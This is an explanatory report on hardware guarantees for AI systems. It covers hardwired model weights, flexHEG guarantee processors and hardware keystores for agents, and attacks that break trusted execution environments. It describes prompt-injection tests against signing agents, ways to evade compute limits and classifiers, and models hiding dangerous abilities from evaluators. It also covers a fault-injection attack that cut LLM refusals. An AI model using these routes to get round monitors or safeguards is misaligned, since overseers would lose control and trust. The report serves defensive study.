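#### Weights in the wiring

Liu and colleagues designed their system for GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI whose weights take 4 bits each and so have only 16 possible values. Each output of a layer has its own block of circuitry, with one region for each value. A wire carries each input to the region for its weight, and the wire's destination is the only record of that weight. The circuit adds up the inputs in each region before multiplying, so it multiplies only once for each value. If inputs of 4, 8 and 2 all have a weight of 1.5, the circuit computes 1.5 × (4 + 8 + 2) = 21.

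This reduces the manufacturing cost. Liu and colleagues estimate that a direct approach, with a separate circuit for each weight, would need more than 200 sets of masks, costing 6 billion dollars in total. Their version uses 16 chips that share 60 of their 70 masks, including all of the most expensive ones, so the masks cost about 65 million dollars.

The layout passed the standard checks that a factory requires, but Liu and colleagues do not report a finished chip, and their speed of 249,960 tokens a second comes from simulation. The system can work on up to 216 conversations at once. If it reaches that speed only when handling all 216, each conversation gets about 1,160 tokens a second, far fewer than the 17,000 that Taalas reports for one user.

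#### Weights in logic gates

Li's estimates for a full chip are less well supported. For a model with 1.1 billion weights, the formula gives an area of 850 square millimetres. Li reduces this to 520 for "optimized synthesis" without showing how. A model with 7 billion weights would need 8 chips if the wiring is compact and 18 if it isn't. The chips would need an ordinary computer to compute attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Li expects this to limit the system to 10 to 20 tokens a second on a standard laptop.

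#### Weights in an open memory layout

Ankhdjet works with models whose weights are all −1, 0 or +1. Each transistor connects to a positive wire, a negative wire or neither, so the chip adds, subtracts or skips instead of multiplying. Pai ran two different sets of weights through the same process. Both layouts passed every check, and they differed only in the masks for the weights. The design targets an old, inexpensive manufacturing process with public specifications. Pai submitted small demonstration chips for a shared production run in 2026 and expects them back in 2027, so all the energy figures come from simulation.

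### What software can still change

In all four designs, software cannot change the hardwired weights. An intruder with a stolen password or administrator access could not alter them, and neither could an AI system running on the chip, even if it took over the host computer. In one respect, this is stronger protection than checking a file against a fused hash, because that check normally happens when the machine loads the file, and an attacker may be able to alter the copy in memory afterwards.

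Li's own security argument is about theft. Li estimates that reading the weights out of a hardwired chip would cost more than 50,000 dollars, compared with 2,000 or less for copying them from a GPU. An attacker might get them more cheaply by measuring the chip's power use over millions of calculations. Secrecy matters to a company that sells a private model, but it doesn't assure the delivery firm's client that the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

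#### Adapters

The behaviour can change even if the hardwired weights cannot. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers add to a fixed model, usually to specialise it for a task, and the HC1 supports the common low-rank type, known as LoRA. A layer with fixed weights *W* and an adapter made of two smaller tables, *A* and *B*, computes:

*y* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

In a model of this size, *W* might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. If *A* has 16 rows and *B* has 16 columns, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. The circuits still calculate *Wx* with the weights built in at the factory, but the chip then adds a correction that anyone with access to the adapter's storage can rewrite.

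If the factory has fixed a single weight at 0.375, an adapter that adds −0.375 cancels it, and the result is always zero. An adapter as thin as the one above can't cancel a whole table of weights, but it can still change the output a great deal.

An adapter adds the results of further training to an otherwise fixed model, and further training can weaken a model's safeguards. The delivery firm could train an adapter on examples of an agent approving 2,000-dollar charges and load it onto an HC1. It could then truthfully tell its client that the model in the silicon is the one they agreed on. Bajic presents adapters as a source of flexibility and does not mention any limit on who may load one.

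A stricter chip could leave out adapters, or accept only those signed with a key whose hash is stored in fuses. Requiring signatures would give the keyholder control over the model's behaviour. The research designs seem likely to become easier to modify, however. Liu and colleagues list adapters as a planned extension, and Li suggests a hybrid chip that keeps 30 to 40 per cent of the weights in rewritable memory so that owners can update the model.

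#### Word vectors and working memory

All three research designs also leave part of the original model out of the fixed circuits. A language model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. Liu and colleagues keep this table in ordinary memory beside each chip, Li leaves it to the host computer, and Pai's compiler records it as outside the read-only memory.

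An operator who can write to the table could swap the entries for "never" and "always". The system prompt would still read "Never spend more than 200 dollars on one delivery", and its hash would be correct, but the model would receive the vectors for "Always spend more than 200 dollars on one delivery". Taalas has not published its design files, so it is unclear whether the HC1 is vulnerable to this swap. In any of these systems, a measured program could hash the table before use, but that would bring back the file check that hardwiring was supposed to make unnecessary.

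Working memory has to be rewritable because its contents depend on the conversation. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to produce later tokens. Pai calls this store the one block that "no amount of area converts into masks". The system prompt reaches the model through this memory, so hardwiring does not fix the prompt either.

The host computer has even more influence in Li's design, because it also chooses each token from the scores the chip returns. If the chip ranks "refuse" first and "pay" second, altered software on the host can pick "pay".

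### Replacing the chip or going around it

A hardwired model, like a fused limit, restricts its owner only as long as the owner keeps using the chip. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B are public, so the delivery firm could retrain a copy, run it on an ordinary GPU and leave the HC1 idle. The model is small enough that a compressed version will run, slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer that heise online mentions for comparison. The client sees only the answers and would have trouble detecting the switch.

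The chip could prove its involvement by signing each answer with its own private key, much as a TEE does. The signature would also have to cover the adapter, the prompt and any table held outside the circuits, because the same chip can give very different answers when any of these changes. The bank would have to require that signature before paying anyone.

The client would still depend on whoever ordered the chip. A developer that wanted a more compliant model could have the factory change two masks, and the chip would look the same from the outside. With Pai's open tools, anyone can work out from a published model where each link in the memory should be, but comparing a finished chip with that layout is much harder. Li estimates that stripping a chip layer by layer and photographing it with an electron microscope takes three to six months for a fairly old manufacturing process. Inspectors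 could examine a random sample from a large batch this way, but they couldn't check the one chip in the delivery firm's depot without destroying it.

### The built-in model may differ from the tested one

Taalas had to round the weights of Llama 3.1 8B heavily for the HC1, because three bits allow only eight values. A hospital that tested the original model on a GPU has therefore not tested the version in the chip. Schnabl and colleagues' 4-bit copy of the same model scored lower than the 16-bit original on a multiple-choice exam, though compression may not have been the only reason.

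Even a conversion that follows the published method can produce a model that differs from the intended one. Pai took the 16-bit weights that Microsoft released for one of its models and rounded them to −1, 0 or +1 with the standard formula. Of the 2,084 million weights, 32 million differed from those in Microsoft's own released rounded version, because they lay close to a boundary between two values. Pai describes the result as "a near twin of the model, not the model". Ankhdjet therefore does not convert such weights unless the user explicitly asks for it.

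Li's design changes more. It sets every weight smaller than 1/64 to zero and leaves out the circuits for those weights. Li expects this to affect 15 to 25 per cent of the weights in a typical compressed model, but has not measured the effect on the model's answers.

The remedy is to test the chip itself. Hardwiring helps because all chips made from the same masks have the same weights. Barring manufacturing defects, a test of one chip is good evidence about the others, as long as they run with the same adapter and settings.

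### Correcting a flaw

Suppose the delivery firm discovers, a month after installing its chips, that a certain phrase in a courier's message makes the model ignore spending limits. The developer could fix an ordinary model by training a corrected version and sending out a new file, but a hardwired model keeps the flaw until its chips are replaced. Taalas's two months begin when it receives the corrected model, so they don't include the time needed to find the fix, test it and install the new chips.

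The cost depends heavily on the size of the model. For GPT-oss 120B, Liu and colleagues estimate 184 million dollars for the first set of chips and 44.3 million for each later change of weights. Their estimates for a first set range from 38 million dollars for a model with 8 billion weights to 462 million for one with a trillion. The 38 million figure is plausible, since Taalas spent about 30 million on the HC1. Li's smaller devices would be cheaper to replace, at roughly 4 million dollars for 10,000 units with 7 billion weights each, but that figure relies on the optimistic estimate of their size.

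The circuits themselves can have flaws. Pai found three short circuits in Ankhdjet's layouts that would otherwise have been built into every chip. They broke none of the factory's design rules, and the usual checks on a whole chip could not have detected them. Pai found them only by comparing each hand-made part with its own circuit diagram.

Li considers hardwiring suitable for stable products that need a new model every year or two, and gives medical diagnosis as an example. A hospital might well want a model that stays exactly as it was when tested. But if that model missed a type of tumour, the hospital would have to stop using the chips, work around the error or load an adapter that corrects it. The adapter would probably be the quickest repair, but a hospital that had ordered chips without adapter support to prevent tampering would not have that option.

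## Hardware that checks rules before an AI system may act

Building a model into a chip preserves its mistakes. An alternative is to leave the model and its goals changeable and build only the limits on its actions into hardware. The developer can then retrain the model, while the hardware blocks any action that breaks a rule.

As Petrie and Aarne point out, a trusted execution environment makes records of a computation hard to falsify, but a developer can still run other software that has no checks in it. The environment therefore can't enforce a rule by itself, and the checking hardware has to be placed where nobody can bypass it.

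### The flexHEG proposal

The most detailed design of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), an idea from the researcher David Dalrymple. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* for ARIA, a British government research funding agency. They want to let states and companies make commitments about their AI chips that rivals can verify without seeing the models.

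Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second, smaller chip called the guarantee processor. A fine mesh of conductors in the enclosure's wall changes its electrical properties if someone drills through it, and a battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Cooling is difficult because a modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that cools it may have to pass through the enclosure's wall. A single enclosure could instead surround a whole rack of chips, which is quicker to design, but one failed part may then force someone to open it.

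#### What the guarantee processor can observe

Petrie and Aarne favour what they call an interlock, in which all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through a component that the guarantee processor controls, so the processor can hold back data as well as inspect it. It might also read the chip's memory, operation counts and power use. Power readings are crude, but an operator can't easily fake them without altering the hardware.

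The AI chip might report false results, so the guarantee processor would recalculate a random sample of them, which doesn't require a fast processor. If the chip falsified 1 per cent of its results, 500 random checks would have about a 99.3 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^500) of catching at least one false result.

#### Rules and responses

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, and several parties might have to sign any change to them. An owner could refuse to install a stricter version, so the processor would stop the chip unless it received a new licence every few months. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what reaches the device and could block a "stop" signal.

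If someone requests a forbidden computation, the guarantee processor blocks it and the chip remains usable. But if someone breaches the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and may also destroy the chip, for example by blowing many tiny fuses. This circuit has no connection to the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)*, the 2024 memo that outlined the design, also suggests a charge of nanothermite, which burns extremely hot, with a safety catch that needs electricity to stay on, so that cutting the power would destroy the chip.

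### One rule from request to refusal

Suppose a hospital's server has the rule "run only models signed after an approved evaluation". Petrie and colleagues describe a setting in which a chip runs only workloads that an authority has signed as safe. They don't specify every step, but a server with that setting could apply the rule like this:

1. An approved evaluator tests a model that reads scans. The model passes, so the evaluator hashes its weights and the software that runs it, and signs the hashes.
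2. A hospital administrator asks the server to run the model and supplies the files with the signed approval.
3. The guarantee processor checks that its own licence is still valid.
4. It checks the signature on the approval against the evaluators' public keys in its ruleset.
5. It hashes the files as they arrive and compares the results with the hashes in the approval.
6. If everything matches, it lets the AI chip start.

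A month later, the developer sends a retrained model that is better at finding a rare tumour. The new weights have a different hash, so the comparison at step 5 fails and the guarantee processor keeps the chip from starting. The hospital can return to the old model at once and use the new one as soon as the evaluator signs it. If the model were hardwired, the hospital would have to wait for new chips before it could use the update.

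The rule is easy to enforce because the server runs nothing without a signature. An administrator who disguised an unapproved model as a weather simulation would gain nothing, since the simulation would need a signature too. A research laboratory couldn't work this way, because it writes new programs every day. Its guarantee processors would have to classify each program by what it does, perhaps from its pattern of memory and power use. Petrie and Aarne expect such a classifier to block some permitted work and miss some forbidden work. A developer who didn't mind being caught could keep adjusting a forbidden program until it passed.

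The signature also can't make up for a poor evaluation. A developer might train a model to hide a dangerous ability during the test, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. They warn against approvals that nobody can withdraw, since a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release.

### Counting computation across many chips

Other rules depend on information that no single chip has. A government might forbid training a model with more than 10^26 operations, but the training is spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

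A simple running total would count some operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends back its result with a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the chips performed only 3,000. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each guarantee processor therefore keeps a list with a separate entry for every chip. When it receives another list, it keeps the higher number for each entry. A's list then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes.

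A developer could try to evade the limit by stopping at 10^26 operations and feeding the half-trained model into a new run as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could accept outside data only if an auditor had inspected it or if someone had recorded its hash at least three months earlier. Ten successive runs would then require more than two years of waiting.

### What has been built

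The 2024 memo predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, given a consolidated research effort. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne cited a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. Power is only one of the signals a guarantee processor would need, and they don't mention an enclosure or any enforcement of rules.

In a later essay published by IFP, an American think tank, members of the flexHEG group still ask for a three-year programme costing about $30 million. They want to build a mature prototype that works in realistic conditions, which industry would then develop into a product. None of these documents describes a complete device, and the request suggests that the effort the memo assumed had not yet happened on that scale. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies were planning, but a three-year programme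 could hardly meet that date.

### Hardware keystores for AI agents

A hardware keystore is a much simpler device that is already common. It is a chip that holds a private key and signs files on request without ever releasing the key. If an AI agent can request signatures, however, an attacker can persuade the agent to request a signature on the wrong file by planting text in an email or document, without stealing the key.

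Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested a defence against this on agents that signed documents rather than payments. The planted text told an agent to sign a different document or to read out the private key. Each model faced 48 attacks with the defence and 48 without it.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
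| gpt-oss-120b | 14.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.7% | 0% |

Sambrook and Sovio left a fourth model out of the combined result because it resisted almost every attack without help. The protected system completed all 10 legitimate tasks that the agents attempted.

The zeros depend on the operator choosing the document to be signed and hashing it before the agent reads anything. Software in front of the keystore then rejects any document with a different hash, so the experiment mainly confirms that this software works. With the software checks turned off, 22.2 per cent of attempts to substitute a document succeeded, even though the key was still in the keystore. The keystore did prevent theft of the key, because there was no key file for the agent to read.

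When the operator can't choose the document in advance, as with the instruction "process my inbox and sign anything that needs signing", the system asks a person to approve each signature. No person took part in these tests, so the requests expired unanswered and the system treated them as refused. The success rate on two models fell from 86.7 and 100 per cent to zero. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that an employee who receives dozens of requests a day might approve a bad one without reading it.

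Sambrook and Sovio also ran the attacks against SoftHSMv2, a program that imitates a secure chip and has no physical protection. They checked that their system worked with a real security chip but did not repeat the attacks on it. The result would probably be the same, because the software compares the hashes before the request reaches the chip. For the same reason, an intruder who took over the operating system could bypass the comparison and ask the keystore to sign anything. The experiment excluded such intruders. A flexHEG would address this threat by making the comparison inside the protected hardware.

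Sambrook and Sovio suggest that the same method could protect payments if the operator fixed the amount and recipient before the agent read an invoice. This would suit a payment that somebody had already decided on, but the delivery firm's agent has to find couriers and agree on prices. The firm would therefore need a looser rule, such as "pay no more than 200 dollars per delivery, and only to accounts on this list". Hardware could check that rule just as exactly, but a fake invoice might still lead the agent to pay 199 dollars to the wrong courier on the list.

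### Provably compliant hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed a stricter standard in *Provably Safe Systems*. Their provably compliant hardware would allow an action only after checking a mathematical proof that the action meets a formal specification. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a short, simple program can check one. A powerful, untrusted AI could therefore write both a program and its proof, and people would need to trust only the checker.

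A short proof shows that the delivery firm's program enforces its limit. Let *t* be the total paid for a delivery, which starts at zero. When a charge *c* arrives, the program pays it only if *t* + *c* ≤ 200, and then adds *c* to *t*. If *t* is at most 200 before a charge, it is at most 200 afterwards, because the program either refuses the charge and leaves *t* unchanged or has checked that the new total is at most 200. So *t* can never exceed 200, whatever charges arrive, which testing a sample of requests could not establish.

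Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs are about symbols and programs, while the serious dangers of AI are in the physical world. Proving that a machine will do no harm would require an accurate model of everything it might affect and precise data about the starting conditions. Dickson argued that neither is available for systems as complicated as a human body or a society, and that advances in AI are unlikely to change this in time.

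His objection applies even to the spending limit. The proof covers the number *t* in the program, but it doesn't show that *t* matches the money that leaves the bank account. It also assumes that the chip carries out each instruction correctly, which an attacker with physical access may be able to prevent. Still, a proof that rules out every programming error in the payment check is useful, and the firm can deal with the remaining risks separately. For a specification such as "this machine harms nobody", a proof about the program would leave nearly the whole problem unsolved.

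Petrie and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with flexHEG. Dalrymple's original vision included permanent limits on future rules, so that no update could, for instance, force chips to report their owners to the authorities. That would require formally defining terms such as "back door" and writing firmware that was correct from the start, because nobody could repair it. They concluded that this was most likely infeasible, at least in early versions.

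### Rules that need a judge

Hardware can enforce a rule exactly when the rule comes down to comparing things that the hardware can read.

| Rule | What the hardware compares | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Run only approved models | Signature and hashes | A mistake by the evaluator |
| Spend at most 200 dollars per delivery | Running total and limit | A bill that arrives outside the system |
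| Pay only listed couriers | Account number and list | A listed courier who never delivers |
| Train with at most 10^26 operations | Operation count and limit | A dangerous model trained with fewer |

The guarantee processor has nothing comparable to read when the rule is "be honest" or "do no harm". Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches software for security flaws. The chip performs the same calculations whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them, so the guarantee processor can't distinguish the two uses. Someone has to judge the user's purpose from information outside the chip.

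A second AI model can act as the judge, but it can also be wrong. Sambrook and Sovio included one in their system and tested it separately, without the hash check or the human approval. The user had asked the agent to sign "contract.txt". When the attacker substituted "appendix_b.txt", the judge prevented all 60 attacks. When the attacker substituted "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the judge flagged none of the 60 attempts, and the attacks succeeded about as often as they had with no protection. Hardware could guarantee that this judge examined every request, but the requests it wrongly approved would still go through.

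A designer can move the judgement to people with more time and information. Under the hospital's rule, the evaluator decides whether the model is safe, and the server only checks the evaluator's signature. The evaluator can still make mistakes, but it makes one careful decision about a model instead of thousands of quick ones about individual answers. This approach works for approving a model but not for supervising what the model later tells each patient.

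The other option is to replace the broad instruction with a narrow one that hardware can check. Instead of "treat our customers fairly", the delivery firm could enforce "charge every customer the same price for the same route". An agent could obey that rule and still treat customers unfairly, for example by giving some of them all the late deliveries.

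## How the hardware guarantees have been broken

Attestation depends on a signing key that never leaves the chip and on memory that outsiders cannot read or alter. Since 2025, researchers have defeated both protections with cheap equipment and access to the inside of the machine, or in one case with only software.

### Three attacks on the memory connection

A server's processor and main memory exchange data over wires that anyone who opens the case can reach. A TEE encrypts this data. Three attacks published in autumn 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the memory and the processor and can observe or change the signals.

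In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University recorded encrypted memory traffic, without altering it, on Intel servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. From the recordings, they worked out the key that signs SGX attestation reports. Anyone with that key can run a program with no protection and still sign a report that it is running inside SGX.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also changes the signals. Its interposer, which KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros, makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that looks harmless. On Intel's SGX, this let the researchers read and write protected memory at will. AMD acknowledges in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that the method could compromise the secrecy and integrity of SEV-SNP virtual machines. AMD's table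 of memory blocks doesn't prevent this, because the table works with addresses, and the interposer changes where an address leads after the processor has checked it.

According to the WireTap researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity. Even though a spending limit is not secret, losing confidentiality harms it at least as much as losing integrity, because anyone who obtains the secret attestation key can sign anything.

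Battering RAM also reopened an older vulnerability. In 2024, the same researchers demonstrated BadRAM, an attack in which a memory module misreports its size and so creates the same confusion between addresses. The equipment for BadRAM cost 10 dollars, according to SecurityWeek. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rated the flaw medium in severity, and both chip makers released fixes. Those fixes don't stop an interposer, and KU Leuven says the weakness Battering RAM exploits lies in the hardware architecture and has no easy remedy.

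#### TEE.fail

The third attack reached the newest servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built an interposer for DDR5 memory from second-hand parts for under 1,000 dollars, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The earlier estimate for such a set-up, around 170,000 dollars, goes back to Lee, Jung and colleagues, who observed which memory addresses a protected program used in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. *TEE.fail* largely refutes the argument, made by some companies that relied on TEEs, that physical attacks need expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory.

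The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which is an obstacle for a burglar but not for an operator, who already has it.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. They did this on fully updated Intel machines that Intel's own checks classed as trusted. With this key, they could sign SGX or TDX reports on any computer, without either protection running. If the delivery firm did this, it could run the program with the 2,000-dollar limit and send the client a report with the measurement that begins 9c41. The certificates, signature, random number and hash of the answer would all pass.

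The result for AMD was narrower. AMD's Secure Processor holds the attestation key outside main memory, so the interposer doesn't reveal it. But Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature to this generation that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but that feature doesn't stop someone from reading the wires. If the delivery firm's payment password were in such a virtual machine, the firm could probably steal it and pay couriers without the program.

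Nvidia's GPUs were affected indirectly, because the GPU's report has to be tied to a report from the CPU, and the researchers could forge the CPU report. They presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran a language model service that passed the checks without any protection. A customer would have had no way to tell that the operator could read the prompts or alter the answers.

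Chuang and colleagues also tested live financial systems. BuilderNet, which helps assemble transactions on the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month, uses TDX so that users don't have to trust the machines' operators. The attack would let an operator see other people's orders and trade ahead of them undetected. In the Secret network, every participating machine holds the same master key, so extracting it from one machine exposed the whole network's private data. According to The Hacker News, there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

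### Encryption that repeats itself

All three attacks rely on the same property of the encryption. Server TEEs encrypt each block of memory with a function of three things:

*c* = E(*k*, *a*, *d*)

Here *k* is the secret key, *a* is the block's address, *d* is the data and *c* is the encrypted result. Including the address makes the same data encrypt differently at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so the same data at the same address always gives the same result under the same key.

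Suppose the payment program keeps its latest decision at one address, and the block holds either "pay" or "refuse". An observer on the wires sees only two patterns. After sending one charge that the program will certainly refuse and noting the pattern, the observer can read every later decision without breaking the encryption. Cryptographic programs also handle small pieces of data that depend on their secret keys, and an observer who recognises enough of these pieces can work out the key. Programmers often write such code so that its running time doesn't reveal the key. The code that Chuang and colleagues attacked had this protection, but they recovered the key from the patterns in memory.

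The repetition also helps an attacker who can write, because an old encrypted block is still valid when it returns to its old address.

Designers know how to prevent this. Intel's original SGX for personal computers included in its encryption a value that changed with every write, and it checked that nobody had altered or replaced the data. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped both protections on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. If each 64-byte block needed an 8-byte counter, for example, the counters for a terabyte would fill an eighth of the memory. The processor would also need further checks on every access to prevent anyone from setting the counters back. Intel has discontinued the older design, partly because it was slow, and has indicated that it can't change the encryption of existing processors through an update.

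### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

Neither Intel nor AMD treated the three attacks as failures of their products. Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against an attacker with physical access. It said it had published this limit in 2021 and declined to register a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix, because SEV-SNP's published threat model excludes physical attacks.

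Excluding physical attacks makes sense for the customers these products were designed for. A bank that rents a server in a large data centre worries about other tenants, remote administrators and flaws in the hypervisor. The building's guards and cameras protect against physical tampering. Protecting against it in the chip as well would leave every customer with less memory and slower performance.

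Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) takes the opposite view of physical access: "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This is wrong as a reading of the vendors' technical documents, but it fairly describes how many people use the products. Chuang and colleagues found that many services adopt TEEs so that users needn't trust the operator, and some let anybody join with a machine at home if its attestation is valid.

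AMD has patched at least one physical attack that it places outside its threat model. In December 2025 it released firmware against a different attack, which might let an attacker run code on the Secure Processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes this attack as outside the threat model too, and the fix as an extra layer of defence. AMD doesn't explain why it treated the two attacks differently. One plausible reason is that firmware could repair this flaw but not the memory encryption.

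### The Milan extraction

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) carried out an attack on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attack doesn't require touching the machine, so an exclusion for physical access doesn't cover it. The attacker has full administrative control of the host and can replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which is possible through the server's remote management system. AMD's threat model assumes an attacker with these powers.

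The target was AMD's method for proving that a machine has its security updates and that nobody has reinstalled older, flawed firmware. AMD gives each firmware version a different signing key, which it derives from a root secret in the chip. In simplified form, with versions numbered up to 255:

s(255) = root secret

s(*v* − 1) = H(s(*v*))

The chip gives firmware version *v* only the value s(*v*), which determines the signing key. Version 20 can compute s(19) by hashing s(20) once, but version 3 can't compute s(20), because that would require reversing the hash. An attacker who takes over version 3 can therefore sign only as version 3 or older, and a client that requires version 20 will reject the report.

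All of this depends on the root secret staying secret. In 2021 AMD disclosed a flaw without giving details, and Shen and Qin used it to run their own code on the Secure Processor under old firmware. They then found that AMD had restricted reads of the critical fuses but not writes, which was enough to recover the root secret. Hashing it 235 times gives s(20), and the secret for any other version is just as easy to compute.

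A Milan machine's report is therefore poor evidence that its firmware is up to date. In the delivery firm's exchange, the client checks that the firmware is recent enough, but a firm that had extracted the root secret could put any version number and any measurement in the report, so it wouldn't need to run the agreed program. Installing AMD's updates doesn't restore the client's confidence, because the secret is fixed at manufacture and the client can't tell whether someone extracted it before the update.

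Shen and Qin reported the first part of the attack to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD acknowledged the first and issued a security notice when the embargo ended on 12 May. The demonstration covers only Milan chips, and later generations may protect the fuses properly. A cautious client could refuse reports from Milan chips, although many Milan servers are still in use.

### FATCAT

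The attacks described so far forge evidence about a program or steal its secrets. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) disturbed the model itself while it ran. An attacker with physical access to a small computer of the kind used in robots removes its heatsink and uses a coil to send a brief electromagnetic pulse into the chip or its memory. The pulse corrupts some of the numbers passing between the two. The attacker needs no password and interacts with the model only through its normal input.

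The researchers assumed a device that starts only authenticated software and protects the stored weights against changes. The attack leaves the stored files untouched, so a hash of the model on disk still matches. The device encrypts its memory but doesn't check whether the contents have been altered, so if a pulse changes an encrypted block, the chip decrypts it to wrong numbers and keeps running.

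Researchers tested two language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on requests that the models should refuse. In one experiment, a single pulse while the weights were loading wiped out one chosen layer and cut refusals by about half or more. The model still gave coherent answers, and the damage lasted until someone reloaded the weights. This fits earlier research, which found that refusal depends on a small part of a model's internal activity that can fail while the rest keeps working.

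The team then disturbed a model that controlled a robot arm. The arm lunged towards its operator, and twice it could have pinched one of the researchers.

Both language models have about a billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading commercial model, and the experiments don't show that larger models on data-centre hardware would fail in the same way. The researchers could also simulate faults on their own copies of these public models to find a good target. An attacker targeting a secret model would have to search by trial and error on the device, which the researchers didn't test. The main experiments used laboratory equipment, but a set-up costing under 1,000 dollars also caused faults on one of the two devices.

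For a public model the attack is mostly unnecessary, because anyone can remove the refusals from their own copy. The attack matters when the device controls something, such as a robot or a payment account, or when the weights exist only inside the device. Hardwired weights would avoid the loading step, though the model's working memory would still be exposed. A separate filter might catch the bad output, but Horvath and colleagues note that a filter on the same chip could suffer the same kind of fault.

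### Seals, sensors and memory checks

A seal on the case is the cheapest defence against an interposer. KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace, which makes physical evidence of opening more valuable. But the seal only helps once someone inspects it. If the delivery firm breaks the seal on Monday and extracts the key, it can forge reports from any computer until the inspector comes. The client would then have reason to distrust everything since the last visit, but couldn't tell from the seal which payments were false.

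Tamper response closes that gap by erasing the keys as soon as someone opens the enclosure. *Zero Trust Execution Environments*, an essay by Flashbots, a company that builds blockchain systems, notes that smart cards and similar chips often have meshes and sensors for this purpose, and often repeat calculations to detect faults. Server TEEs generally lack these protections. A smart card is a single small chip that performs few tasks, while a server has many memory modules that technicians replace when they fail. A mesh around the processor alone would not stop an interposer, because the wires to the memory would remain outside. The proposed flexHEG enclosure would contain both the processor and the memory.

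Memory checks could stop some of the attacks without any enclosure. The processor stores a short tag with each block, computed from the data, the address and a secret key, and recomputes it on every read. Data damaged by a fault would almost certainly fail the check, so this might have caught many of FATCAT's errors, though not errors inside the GPU's own calculations. Intel offers an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, and says it gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It doesn't prevent TEE.fail, which only needs to read memory. Stopping that requires encryption whose output never repeats, and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Programs could disguise their own data in the meantime, but the *TEE.fail* paper expects this to be expensive.

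### Proving where the machine is

Since the chips can't yet resist an attacker with physical access, some researchers try to prove that no attacker has it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that attestation identifies the code a machine is running but not where the machine is, so a genuine report could come from a guarded data centre or from a garage.

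The design requires a second report, from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in many servers that records how the machine started and signs its own reports. The cloud company issues a certificate for the TPM in each of its machines. The verifier checks that the processor's report, backed by the chip maker's key, and the TPM's report, backed by the cloud company's key, describe the same machine. Without that check, an operator could combine a forged processor report from a machine outside the data centre with a real TPM report from inside it.

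Rezabek and colleagues built this for Intel TDX on Google's cloud. The same method doesn't yet work on AMD's system, which records too little about what happens after launch. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate group of organisations, keeps a shared public register of where specific chips are located. Its members may witness a machine in person before adding it, and each addition needs a majority vote.

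TEE Anchor is simpler. Each processor has a unique identification number, which appears in the chip maker's certificates or the attestation report. The organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate for that number. A client checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the organisation has endorsed the processor's number. If the delivery firm stole a key from a server in its depot, its forged reports would still carry the depot chip's number, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that chip. The second check would fail unless the data centre had endorsed the depot's server.

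In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. It worked with Intel's and AMD's formats. It also worked with Arm's, but only in an emulator, because no Arm hardware of this type was available. Sakurai works for Acompany, which has a confidential-computing laboratory. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD lets registered cloud companies use a special signing key that identifies them.

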